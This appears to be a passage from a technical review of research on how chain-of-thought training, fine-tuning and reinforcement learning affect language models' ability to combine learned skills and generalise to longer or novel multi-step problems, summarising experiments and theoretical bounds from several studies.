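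Another term appears if the steps change between training and the new problem. For each step, it is the largest difference in average loss between the two kinds of data, across all predictors in the model's class. For example, a model that learned to translate French from news articles might struggle if its first step produced French legal prose. These differences add up over the chain, so a small change in every step can matter more in a long problem than in a short one.

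### From short chains to longer ones

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues created Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a sequence of Greek letters. An operation may reverse the sequence, swap letters in fixed pairs, duplicate each letter, remove consecutive repeats, or move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on about 5,000 steps in total, arranged as single-step problems, three-step problems, or a mixture of three- and five-step problems. Some models learned to write every intermediate result and others only the final one. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems, averaged over three training runs.

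| Training problems | Writes steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Single-step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three-step | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three- and five-step | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

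Writing out the steps made a large difference in every case, and training on three-step problems carried over well to problems three times as long. But accuracy still fell faster than expected. The model solved 99.3 per cent of three-step problems and 79.3 per cent of nine-step problems, whereas it would have solved about 98 per cent of the nine-step problems if each step had stayed equally reliable.

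The steps of a long problem were probably less familiar to the model than they look. At each step, the model copies out the list of operations still to come, and three-step training included no list of nine. Single-step training included no copying of remaining operations, which may explain why models trained that way did so much worse. Their weaker results are also an early sign that training on separate skills may not transfer to whole tasks. The theorem assumes training examples for every step of the target problem, including these longer lists, so the successes at nine steps go beyond what it guarantees.

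In another experiment, which resembles the "jump" split of SCAN, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the single-step ones. Models that wrote steps still solved between 66.7 and 87.1 per cent of nine-step problems, depending on which operation was removed. The lowest score was for duplication, where a model that gave only the final result solved 3.4 per cent. Unlike the networks in the SCAN experiments, Qwen3 had already been trained on a great deal of text, which probably included reversing and duplicating in many contexts.

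Two models were fine-tuned on 30,000 problems from a dataset related to GSM8K, then tested on GSM8K. With worked solutions, Qwen 2.5 3B's score rose from 64.4 to 79.2 per cent. With answers only, its score fell to 19.4 per cent, presumably because the training taught it to stop writing steps it could already write. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer changed the score by less than a point. This is weak evidence about new combinations, because the two datasets are closely related and the experiment did not control which combinations of steps appeared in training.

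### Writing down the state

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the text has to contain what the next step needs. They removed the remaining operations and the input sequence from each written step of Atom-Task. Average accuracy fell from 96.9 to 95.6 per cent on three-step problems and from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent on seven-step problems. The question still listed all the operations, so a model could in principle look back and work out how far it had got, but it would have to do this extra task at every step, and the task gets harder as the chain grows.

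Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, found a larger effect on a task where a model recovers linear equations from the values of their variables and then uses the equations to compute new values. Their chains of thought normally repeat the relevant conditions before each step. Without this repetition, accuracy on problems with unfamiliar numbers of variables and equations fell from 94.7 to 12.6 per cent in one version of the task and from 95.2 to 55.8 per cent in another. Accuracy on the training problems also fell steeply, so the repetition helped the model learn the task as well as generalise from it.

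### What a network learns from two-step chains

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, looked for the same mechanism inside a network. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and used them to make 40,000 facts of the form "Lima is the capital of Peru". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on two-step questions built from 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent appeared in training only as single facts, and the hardest test questions each combined two of these.

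When trained to give only final answers, the transformer eventually learned to answer new two-step questions about the larger group of facts, long after it had memorised the training questions. It never learned to combine facts from the smaller group, even after millions of training steps. When trained to write the middle entity first, it answered nearly all the new questions about the larger group correctly within about 4,000 training steps, and also learned to combine facts from the smaller group.

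Yao and colleagues say that this test also used new pairs of relations, but their appendix describes dividing the facts, not the relations. If both groups of facts used the same relations, most pairs would have appeared in training, since there were roughly 270,000 training questions and only 40,000 possible pairs. The clearest novelty is that the model had never used these facts in a chain.

To learn how the trained networks reached their answers, the researchers translated each network's internal state after each layer into the closest word. They also replaced parts of that state with values from other inputs to find which parts affected the result. The network trained on chains found the middle entity in one pass, by layer 3 for the larger group of facts and layer 5 for the smaller, and output it. In the next pass it used that entity and the second relation, and did not use the start of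 the question. The network trained on final answers had to do both steps in one pass, and found the middle entity only at layer 5 of 8.

The more convincing of Yao and colleagues' two explanations is that different layers represent the same entity in different ways, so the upper layers may be unable to use what the lower layers have found. Writing the entity down avoids this mismatch, because the network was trained to look up every fact from a written entity. They also suggest that finding the middle entity earlier leaves more layers for the second step, but this can't be the main benefit of a written chain, where the second step gets a whole new pass through the network.

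However, the network failed on three-step questions after training on one- and two-step questions, so it had not learned a rule that it could repeat indefinitely. It succeeded when the researchers split each three-step question into two overlapping two-step questions, and it scored above 90 per cent once the training data included three-step questions. Atom-Task models may have done better on longer chains because they rewrote the remaining task at each step, which made late steps look more like early ones. In Yao and colleagues' format, the model has to find its place in a list of three relations after training on lists of at most two.

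Training on the chains also worked when some examples contained errors. Wrong final entities did little harm when they appeared in fewer than a fifth of the two-step examples, but replacing both the middle and final entities did much more harm, even in 5 or 10 per cent of examples.

### The size of a step

Merging steps shortens a chain but increases the number of kinds of step to learn. With ten possible operations, a model that carries out two at a time has 100 kinds of step to learn instead of ten. If it carries out all five operations in a five-operation chain at once, it has 100,000.

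Wang and colleagues compared training on full chains, partial chains and final answers alone. One task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. The models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10, a length between the two. Without steps, accuracy fell from 97 per cent on familiar lengths to 14 per cent on the new length. With full chains, it fell from 99.5 to 75 per cent.

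Across the four tasks in Wang and colleagues' main table, models trained on full chains average 99 per cent in distribution and 86 per cent outside it, while models trained without steps average 67 and 12 per cent. Wang and colleagues summarise the performance of the models without steps as about 80 and 10 per cent. Even with up to 10 million examples, which they tried on two tasks, these models reached nearly perfect accuracy in distribution but only about 30 per cent outside it.

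Models trained on chains with many steps missing also generalised worse. But Wang and colleagues removed steps at random, which made the chains irregular as well as coarser, so the results don't isolate the effect of step size. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) merged steps systematically in *Zipping the Thought*. They trained models on arithmetic problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on problems with 32 to 104. Some models wrote the result of every operation, while others combined two or four operations in each step. At every model size they tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, models using coarser steps needed more training to reach the same accuracy.

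Coarse steps also limited which problems the models could solve. After supervised fine-tuning on chains that always combined two operations in each step, models solved longer problems with an even number of operations but failed on those with an odd number, which leave one operation unpaired. They had learned the pair as one unit and could not perform a single operation alone. Later reinforcement learning on problems with odd numbers of operations taught them to perform single operations, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

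The order of the steps also mattered. Training on chains that worked through a problem in one direction carried over to longer problems, but training on chains that grouped the steps hierarchically did not. A longer problem adds levels to the hierarchy, so it may require kinds of steps that shorter problems don't.

Finer steps make the model write more text for every problem, so a developer with plenty of varied data may prefer coarser ones. Matsutani and colleagues found that when data was scarce, repeating the same examples helped models that wrote out the combined operations but hurt models that left some operations out.

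### Why ordinary text supplies the steps

In these experiments, researchers wrote the chains used for training. Language models trained on ordinary text, where few documents contain worked solutions, also benefit from writing out steps. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) explains this by how information is spread across documents, each of which usually covers a few closely related subjects. An encyclopaedia article about France names its capital, and the article about Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts link France directly to its capital's climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections it has often seen instead of one it has hardly seen.

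In terms of probability, let A be what the model knows, C what it wants to know and B something in between. If B carries all the influence of A on C, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

A model can learn both probabilities on the right without ever seeing A and C together. Prystawski and colleagues prove that this indirect estimate has less systematic error than a direct one when the variables form a row and the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training. Their proof assumes that training also pulls every estimate somewhat towards equal probabilities.

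Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and matches its neighbour 90 per cent of the time. Variables two places apart then match 82 per cent of the time. If a bias towards equal probabilities leads the model to estimate 80 per cent for neighbours, its indirect estimate for variables two places apart, made through the variable between them, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Its direct estimate is 50 per cent, because it has no data on that pair.

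They then trained small transformers on artificial networks of 100 variables. Each training example showed only a cluster of variables that influenced each other, and some strongly related pairs never appeared together. For those pairs, models that first generated the values of other variables estimated the probability of one variable given the other much better than models that answered directly. The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Generating irrelevant variables did not help.

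The benefit of intermediate steps depended on the training data. When each example showed nearly all the variables, the steps made little difference. When the examples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the models never learned reliable steps to combine. For pairs that had appeared together in local clusters, direct answers were already almost perfect. Local data also made training more efficient. A model that saw nearly all the variables at once, including the relevant pairs, and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to match the best results.

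This fits the uneven gains from chain-of-thought prompting outside mathematics. Many documents may directly state the answer to a common question, so reasoning steps add little. Steps should help more when a question connects subjects that people rarely discuss together. However, the experiments used simple variables with known relationships, and real text is local in more complicated ways.

### When decomposition makes learning cheaper

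A drawback of training on steps is that someone has to provide the intermediate results. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, count how many of these a learner needs. In their model, a fixed but unknown rule turns the current state and the next input into a new state, much as each swap in a list changes the positions of a set of cups. The learner must predict the state after T inputs and can query the correct state at any point.

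Full chains don't reduce the number of answers the learner has to request in the worst case. If d measures how complicated the possible rules are, a learner that always requests the full chain may need about d problems with T answers each, while one that requests only final states may need about dT problems with one answer each. In both cases, the total number of answers is proportional to dT. But full chains require fewer problems, and learning from final states alone can be computationally infeasible.

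Splitting the problem into pieces does not by itself reduce the number of examples needed. If a problem has L pieces and the learner gets each wrong with probability at most 1/(4L), it gets the whole problem wrong at most a quarter of the time. But learning single steps accurately enough to chain T of them takes about dT examples, which cancels the saving.

Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by combining decomposition with boosting, an established method that trains several models in turn, focuses each on the cases earlier ones got wrong, and combines their outputs by vote. Their algorithm requests only the states at the boundaries between pieces. Applying this method once reduces the dependence on length from T to about √T. Applying it repeatedly, to pieces of pieces, makes the number of requests grow more slowly than any fixed power of T.

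This saving assumes that requesting a state takes the same effort at step 3,000 as at step 3. That is reasonable when a program can compute the later state quickly in parallel, but a person might have to work through all 3,000 steps. The theory also requires that each state contain everything relevant about the past and that the rule stay the same throughout. These requirements are similar to the conditions for Liang and colleagues' bound.

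A similar method works with rewards in place of supplied states. Suppose a model gets ten-step pieces right half the time. It will get all ten pieces of a 100-step problem right only about once in 1,000 attempts, so training on whole problems would rarely give it a success to learn from. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner can train on the pieces first and build up to full-length problems. How much training this takes depends on how often the model succeeds at the short pieces. Their method needs a checker that can judge the state at the end of each piece, not just the final answer.

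## Training on separate skills, on whole tasks and with rewards

In experiments, models trained on separate skills usually got better at those skills but not much better at combining them. Training on even short combinations helped far more. A developer might have expected separate training to be enough, because the theorem of Liang and colleagues suggests that a model can solve a new problem if it has learned every step. Short exercises on separate skills are also easy to write and mark.

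### Single operations and sequences of operations

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on five data structures: arrays, search trees, heaps, hash maps and Bloom filters. One copy of Qwen3 4B trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another trained on sequences of operations and had to give the final state. Both trained with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training structures had 5 to 10 elements, and the sequences had 5 to 10 operations. The tests used up to 30 of each.

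At the simplest of the three difficulty levels, every operation was an insertion. Both copies got better at single insertions. Training on single operations improved performance on sequences only marginally, and training on sequences clearly did better.

At the next level, the sequences mixed insertions with deletions. Training on single operations now gave little or no improvement on sequences, and the results were similar for OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, the copy trained on sequences did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on them.

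The hardest level used segment trees, which require the model to split a list repeatedly and then merge summaries of the parts. For example, to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in [3, −1, 4], the model splits the list into [3, −1] and [4]. The best run on the left sums to 3 and the best on the right to 4, but a run can also cross the join. The best run ending at the join sums to 2 and the best starting there sums to 4, so together they give the answer, 6. The model therefore has to carry several results from each branch to the merge.

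All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the separate skills of splitting, summarising and merging. The copy trained on separate skills did little better than the original model on whole trees, and its accuracy soon fell to near zero as the lists grew. Training on whole trees improved accuracy substantially, but it still dropped steeply with longer lists.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A sequence contains several operations, so the copy trained on sequences practised more operations in the same number of training steps. And this type of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns almost nothing when nearly all of them succeed. The segment-tree result shows that knowing the separate skills isn't enough, but it gives little evidence about what harder exercises on those skills might add.

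He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on step-by-step solutions that a program wrote from fixed templates for the mixed sequences. This worked well on problems of the lengths used in training, but accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. It fell less with reinforcement learning.

Training on whole tasks did not teach the model skills it lacked. The trained model still outperformed the original on trees more lopsided than those in training, but it improved only modestly on tasks that needed a new skill, such as splitting points in two dimensions or recognising a search tree in a story about clinic appointments. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks helped much more.

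### Errors that add up and states that training misses

He and colleagues explain the poor transfer with a bound on how often a model fails a whole task. Let ε be its error rate on single-operation exercises. Then

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

where C measures how well the exercises cover the situations that arise in the whole task. A situation here means the operations that could come next, together with their inputs. For each situation, add up the probabilities of meeting it at each step, assuming no earlier mistakes, and divide by its share of the exercises. C is the largest of these ratios.

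For a task with T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T only when the exercises contain situations in the same proportions as the whole task. The bound is then Tε, so errors add up even with ideal exercises. With poorly matched exercises, C can be far larger. Suppose every sequence passes once through a situation that appears in one in a thousand exercises. A model that fails only in that situation would get 99.9 per cent of exercises right but every sequence wrong.

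Switching between skills makes such gaps more likely, because one skill has to work on another's output. Branches add another gap, because the model has to choose between operations that are ready at the same time, and exercises with a single operation never include that choice. The bound then gives no guarantee, even for a model that is perfect at every separate skill.

Transfer in the other direction, from whole sequences to single operations, is easier to explain because errors can't add up across steps. A sequence begins with a single operation. If a mistake there ruins the final answer, a model that rarely fails whole sequences must rarely fail that operation.

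The bound assumes that a model performs an operation as reliably in the middle of a longer problem as in isolation. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the guarantee optimistic.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made sure that their model had learned the parts before they tested combinations. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names, such as func_16, which removes consecutive repeats, and func_15, which puts each character in angled quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», so the model has to apply the functions in the right order.

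Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. The researchers gave it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed. In the next stage, they trained it on problems that used some of the functions and gave only their names. The tests used the other functions, which it had never combined in training.

Reinforcement learning on single-function problems raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but accuracy stayed below 25 per cent on combinations of two functions and near zero on three or more. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model solved 64 per cent of new pairs, 27 per cent of combinations of three and about 15 per cent of combinations of four.

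Rewards seem to have mattered as well as the choice of problems. For comparison, the researchers used rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions. The resulting model solved only 15 per cent of new pairs and at most 2.6 per cent of combinations of three.

The errors suggest that the model had lacked the ability to combine functions before reinforcement learning on pairs. On three-function problems, over half the failures of the models without this training came from ignoring the combination, for instance by analysing only one function. Most of the rest came from misreading the nesting. After the training, the model no longer ignored the combination, and its main error was applying a single function incorrectly.

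Practice at combining string functions also helped with Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle with a target number. On puzzles with three numbers, a model that had learned the basic arithmetic scored about 17 per cent. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20 per cent, and including pairs of them raised it to 35 per cent. A model without the arithmetic training failed completely, so practice at combining functions did not replace the arithmetic skills.

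Critics of reinforcement learning have argued that it only increases how often a model gives answers it could already find. Yuan and colleagues tested this by checking whether the starting model could catch up when allowed many attempts. On five-function problems, the model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 points when one correct answer in 1,024 attempts was enough. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a transformer whose earlier training data were fully known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then levelled off.

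How skills are arranged in a combination also affects how well it transfers. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models directly with reinforcement learning on Countdown. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with forms of expression absent from training. They remained weaker at expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 7)), than at others of the same depth.

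### What demonstrations and rewards contribute

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the string task to separate learning the functions from learning which earlier results to pass to each one. Some of their problems branch and merge, as in f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)).

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on solutions to three-function problems, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning for 300 steps. The table shows accuracy on new four-function problems.

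| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8 |
| Then rewards on single functions | 14.8 |
| Then rewards on three-function problems | 42.6 |

Another experiment removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning stage. Adding exercises on those functions alone did little to improve accuracy on deeper problems that used them, but adding combinations that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy.

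Kong and colleagues conclude that the two stages have different roles. Solutions written by others show the skills in use, but each skill tends to appear alongside the same others, so a model can learn the sequence as a single unit. During reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts vary, and rewards favour the variations that work. For this to happen, the model must try a useful step at least occasionally, which is one reason the earlier demonstrations matter. When the demonstrations left out four functions, accuracy on new three-function problems after reinforcement learning was 36 per cent instead of 55 per cent.

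Models did best on new combinations when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had no combinations in common, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered every combination in the reinforcement learning stage. A developer with a limited set of problems may therefore do better to divide them between the two stages than to use them all in both.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a similar dependence on demonstrations. They gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They first trained the model on solutions of two to five steps that worked forwards, backwards or a mixture of both, and then trained it with rewards on problems of six to nine steps.

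When the model had only forward solutions to learn from, its accuracy levelled off at about 60 per cent. With only backward solutions, it levelled off at about 50 per cent. With both, it reached at least 95 per cent, mostly because the model learned which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge from the rewards. Their result doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues', since a model can learn to combine familiar procedures or choose between them without inventing a new one.

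### Teaching a skill to follow another

Training on separate skills can work better if the exercises look more like the middle of a longer solution. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a string of random letters, marked as an earlier piece of reasoning, between some of the questions and their solutions. The model learned to apply a skill after other text without training on any real combination of skills.

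In one test, the model had to find the next letter of the alphabet and then do a multiplication using that letter's character code. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3.6 per cent after training on ordinary solutions to the two separate tasks, and 96.3 per cent after training with the random letters. Every trace used only the multiplication procedure after ordinary training, while 98.9 per cent used both procedures after training with the random letters.

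This was the most striking case. The same change added only about 2 points on two other pairs of string skills. When the researchers trained a model for each skill and then merged the models' weights, the change lowered the score on one of those pairs from 54.8 to 19.2 per cent. On the MATH competition problems, the average rose from 44.6 to 46.5 per cent.

The method also relied on a program that was given in advance the number of skills the problem needed. After the first piece of reasoning, the program added a marker to make the model write another, so the model did not have to work out when to continue.

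Training on a few combined problems could remove much of the difference. After fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to at most 500 of them, Qwen scored 89.0 per cent on one task if it had started with ordinary training and 88.4 per cent if it had started with the random letters.

### Exploring, combining and changing strategy

Skills are harder to separate in mathematics. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, built a benchmark from 40 problem generators and divided generalisation into three kinds, following the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity:

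- Exploratory generalisation applies a familiar method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on 8-sided ones.
- Compositional generalisation combines methods learned separately.
- Transformative generalisation requires abandoning a familiar method that no longer works for a different one.

Each experiment trained Qwen 2.5 7B with rewards on 1,000 problems. Gains in the exploratory tests were often large. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30 to 91 per cent at the training difficulty and reached 83 per cent on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points at the training difficulty but by only 8 on harder problems. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3 per cent even when the training included problems one level easier.

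For the compositional tests, the model was trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that needed both. It improved a great deal on some of the separate skills, for example from 13 to 69 per cent on problems about rotating polygons, but it typically gained less than 6 percentage points on the combined problems.

Accuracy on transformative problems often stayed at zero. The only notable gain was 10 points, on simple variants that the old method could still solve. On one matrix task, training lowered accuracy from 70 to 40 per cent, apparently because it strengthened a method that did not suit the test.

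Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak compositional results to training that never rewarded combining skills. This fits their own experiments, but solving OMEGA's combined problems also takes more than applying one skill after another. In one example, the model is trained to find common factors of whole numbers and real roots of polynomials. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. This factor has no real roots, so listing the polynomials' real roots would not reveal it. The solver has to compare what remains after dividing those roots out, a step that neither kind of training problem requires.

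Results from programming support this explanation. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote simulations of moving objects. Some problems combined features in ways it had not seen, such as a box that moves and rotates. On certain combinations, the model passed every check on almost none of the problems before reinforcement learning and on 60 to 70 per cent afterwards. The paper suggests that such programs are easier to combine because the model can join existing pieces of code without inventing a new reasoning step. The model still scored near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

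### Why learning the steps can be enough and still fail

The theorem and the failed transfers involve different training data. Liang and colleagues assume that the examples of each step come from correct solutions to the target problem, so an example of the fourth step includes everything the model would see at that point. A typical exercise on a separate skill, such as insertion, starts from a fresh input and ends after one operation, so it prepares the model for a different situation even when the operation is the same.

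| Situation in a whole task | Separate-skill training | Whole-task training |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a skill to a fresh input | Covered | Covered at the start |
| Applying it to another skill's output | Covered only if the exercises include similar inputs | Covered |
| Carrying on after a completed step | Missing | Covered |
| Choosing which branch to work on next | Missing | Covered if the tasks branch |

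The two bounds also behave similarly. When the exercises match the whole task perfectly, He and colleagues' bound becomes the number of steps times the error rate, much like the sum of step losses in Liang and colleagues' theorem. When the exercises don't match the task, C grows in one bound and the term for changed steps grows in the other. So learning the steps is enough only if the model learns them in the situations where it will need them.

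This also helps explain why separate-skill training sometimes works. Liang and colleagues' model solved most five-operation problems after training on single operations. The output of each operation resembled the training inputs for the next, and the model had probably already learned to follow lists of instructions. Yuan and colleagues' model had to recall functions from meaningless names, and often did not attempt the combination. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

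Training data can cover the right situations without including every combination. Training on pairs of functions helped with combinations of four because many of the same situations recur, such as taking a previous result, choosing the next function and continuing. Longer problems still contain new situations, which is consistent with accuracy falling as length increased in nearly all these experiments.

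Rewards may widen the coverage further, because reinforcement learning makes the model continue from its own earlier steps, including wrong ones, whereas fine-tuning on perfect solutions shows it only correct intermediate states. The model can then learn to detect and correct mistakes. He and colleagues did not test whether this is why reinforcement learning did better on long sequences, and the rigid templates in their fine-tuning data could be another reason.

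### Larger models and less artificial tasks

The evidence on separate skills comes mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and from problems generated by programs. None of these studies trained one of the strongest current models, whose earlier training probably included many combinations of skills.

*Composition-RL* (2026) extends part of the result to models of up to 30 billion parameters and to existing mathematics problems. It joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.3 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For the largest model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. However, the prompt states how the problems connect, so the model has to carry a result forward but does not have to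 decide which skills to combine.

A small pilot by He and colleagues also tested tool use, where a model answers a request by writing calls to outside programs. They trained one copy of Qwen3 4B on 300 requests that each needed a single call, and another on 300 that each needed several. The first copy did poorly on requests that needed several calls, while the second did well on both kinds. But the model had to write all the calls in one reply, before seeing any results, as when a user asks for the weather in several cities. The pilot therefore tested whether it could recognise and write several calls, not whether it could use the output of one call in the next.

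## Whether chains follow a procedure or match patterns

In nearly all of those training experiments, accuracy fell as problems grew longer, even for models that were good at every separate step. Some researchers conclude from results like these that a chain of thought only looks like a procedure. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that follows a procedure should be accurate on any problem if it can do all the steps.
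2. In fact, accuracy falls as problems become less like the exemplars or the training data, even when the steps stay the same.
3. So the model isn't following a procedure. It matches each problem to similar ones it has seen and adapts their solutions.

The first premise is too strong, because a model that follows a procedure with occasional slips will also fail on long problems. A fall in accuracy with length is therefore consistent with both following a procedure and matching patterns. Other mistakes are more informative. If a model can do two operations in a row but fails at one of them alone, or reaches the right answer after writing the wrong steps, it is probably not following the procedure its text describes.

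### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on picking non-neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. They drew a dependency graph for each problem. To work out 7 × 49, for example, the solver multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6. It then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and puts 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

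Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. To test whether training would help, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, most of the possible problems up to a set size. It was then nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out the intermediate steps, and when they trained either version far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off.

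Wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the models learned to predict it without doing the whole multiplication. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers came with at least one error in the steps. Dziri and colleagues also searched the training data for the test calculations and found that parts of a calculation occurred there much more often when the model solved the problem than when it failed.

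Dziri and colleagues conclude that models match pieces of a new graph to pieces they have already seen. The correct answers after faulty steps are good evidence for this, since the written working can't have been their only source. The frequency result is weaker evidence, because common calculations may also be easier. They acknowledge that the way the working is set out matters too. A prompt from Chen, Pan and colleagues that labelled the skill used in each step worked well on the same kind of number-picking task.

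### Prompts for stacking blocks

Worked examples in a prompt might teach a procedure even if fine-tuning does not. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the solver rearranges blocks one at a time. In their main test, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

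The prompts ranged from general to specific. One showed how to check that each action in a plan is allowed, which applies to any planning problem of this type. Another showed a procedure that takes every stack apart and then builds the goal, which works for all Blocksworld problems. A third covered only the single-stack problems. The exemplars for those problems had two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20. The table shows percentage accuracy on 261 single-stack problems.

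| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| How to check any plan | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Procedure for all block problems | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Procedure for single stacks | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the exemplars. Stechly and colleagues conclude that chains help only when the exemplars are so specific that the model can nearly copy them. The drop on taller stacks fits this conclusion, but the table supports it less than they suggest, because the procedure for all block problems did almost as well as the specific one with two of the models and clearly better with Claude 3 Opus.

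Stechly and colleagues also tried to rule out accumulating errors as the cause of failure. They gave models nested sums such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9. Only 118 single operations are possible in such problems, and all five models got every one right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions, so they argue that it had not learned the algorithm. But a long expression also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly, and testing single operations doesn't measure either skill. A study by He and colleagues found the same gap between single steps and whole problems with segment trees.

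The procedure for coin-flip problems did carry over to longer ones. Given exemplars, GPT-4 Turbo was perfect on problems of up to four flips and stayed above 90 per cent until they reached 31 flips. It did much worse at joining last letters, although an older model with least-to-most prompting had kept most of its accuracy on long lists. How far a procedure carries over therefore depends a good deal on the task and on how the prompt divides it into steps.

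Neither study tested a reasoning model. Later work found that o1 did much better than its predecessors on planning puzzles, so the two studies' scores are a poor guide to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

### Two operations on four letters

Nobody can say exactly how far a test problem is from a commercial model's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applied to APPL, F1 gives NCCY, and F2 then gives CCYN. The models wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

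In one experiment, the training examples applied two string operations in three combinations: F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1. The test examples applied F2 twice. The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct answer only 0.01 per cent of the time, even though the training included F2 as a second step. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the models continuing as they had for the most similar combination in training.

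Another model was trained only on F1 followed by F2, then tested on the reverse order. It always wrote the wrong intermediate string and the right final answer, because it still applied F1 first and these two operations give the same result in either order. With a pair of operations whose order does matter, the score on the reversed test was zero.

Changes in length caused equally complete failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, two ordinary language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, solved every new two-operation problem but none with one operation, and at most 0.26 per cent with three. Accumulating errors can't explain the failures on shorter problems.

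These results are strong evidence that the models had not learned the intended procedure, but little in their training data would have led them to learn it. If the data contains only F1 followed by F2, nothing in it shows that the labels mean anything, and if it contains only four-letter strings, nothing shows how to handle a fifth letter. Liang and colleagues' models did much better on longer problems when their training was more varied. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, mixing lengths in the training text improved performance on other lengths, and the model quickly learned a previously unseen combination from further training in which only 0.015 per cent of the data came from that combination.

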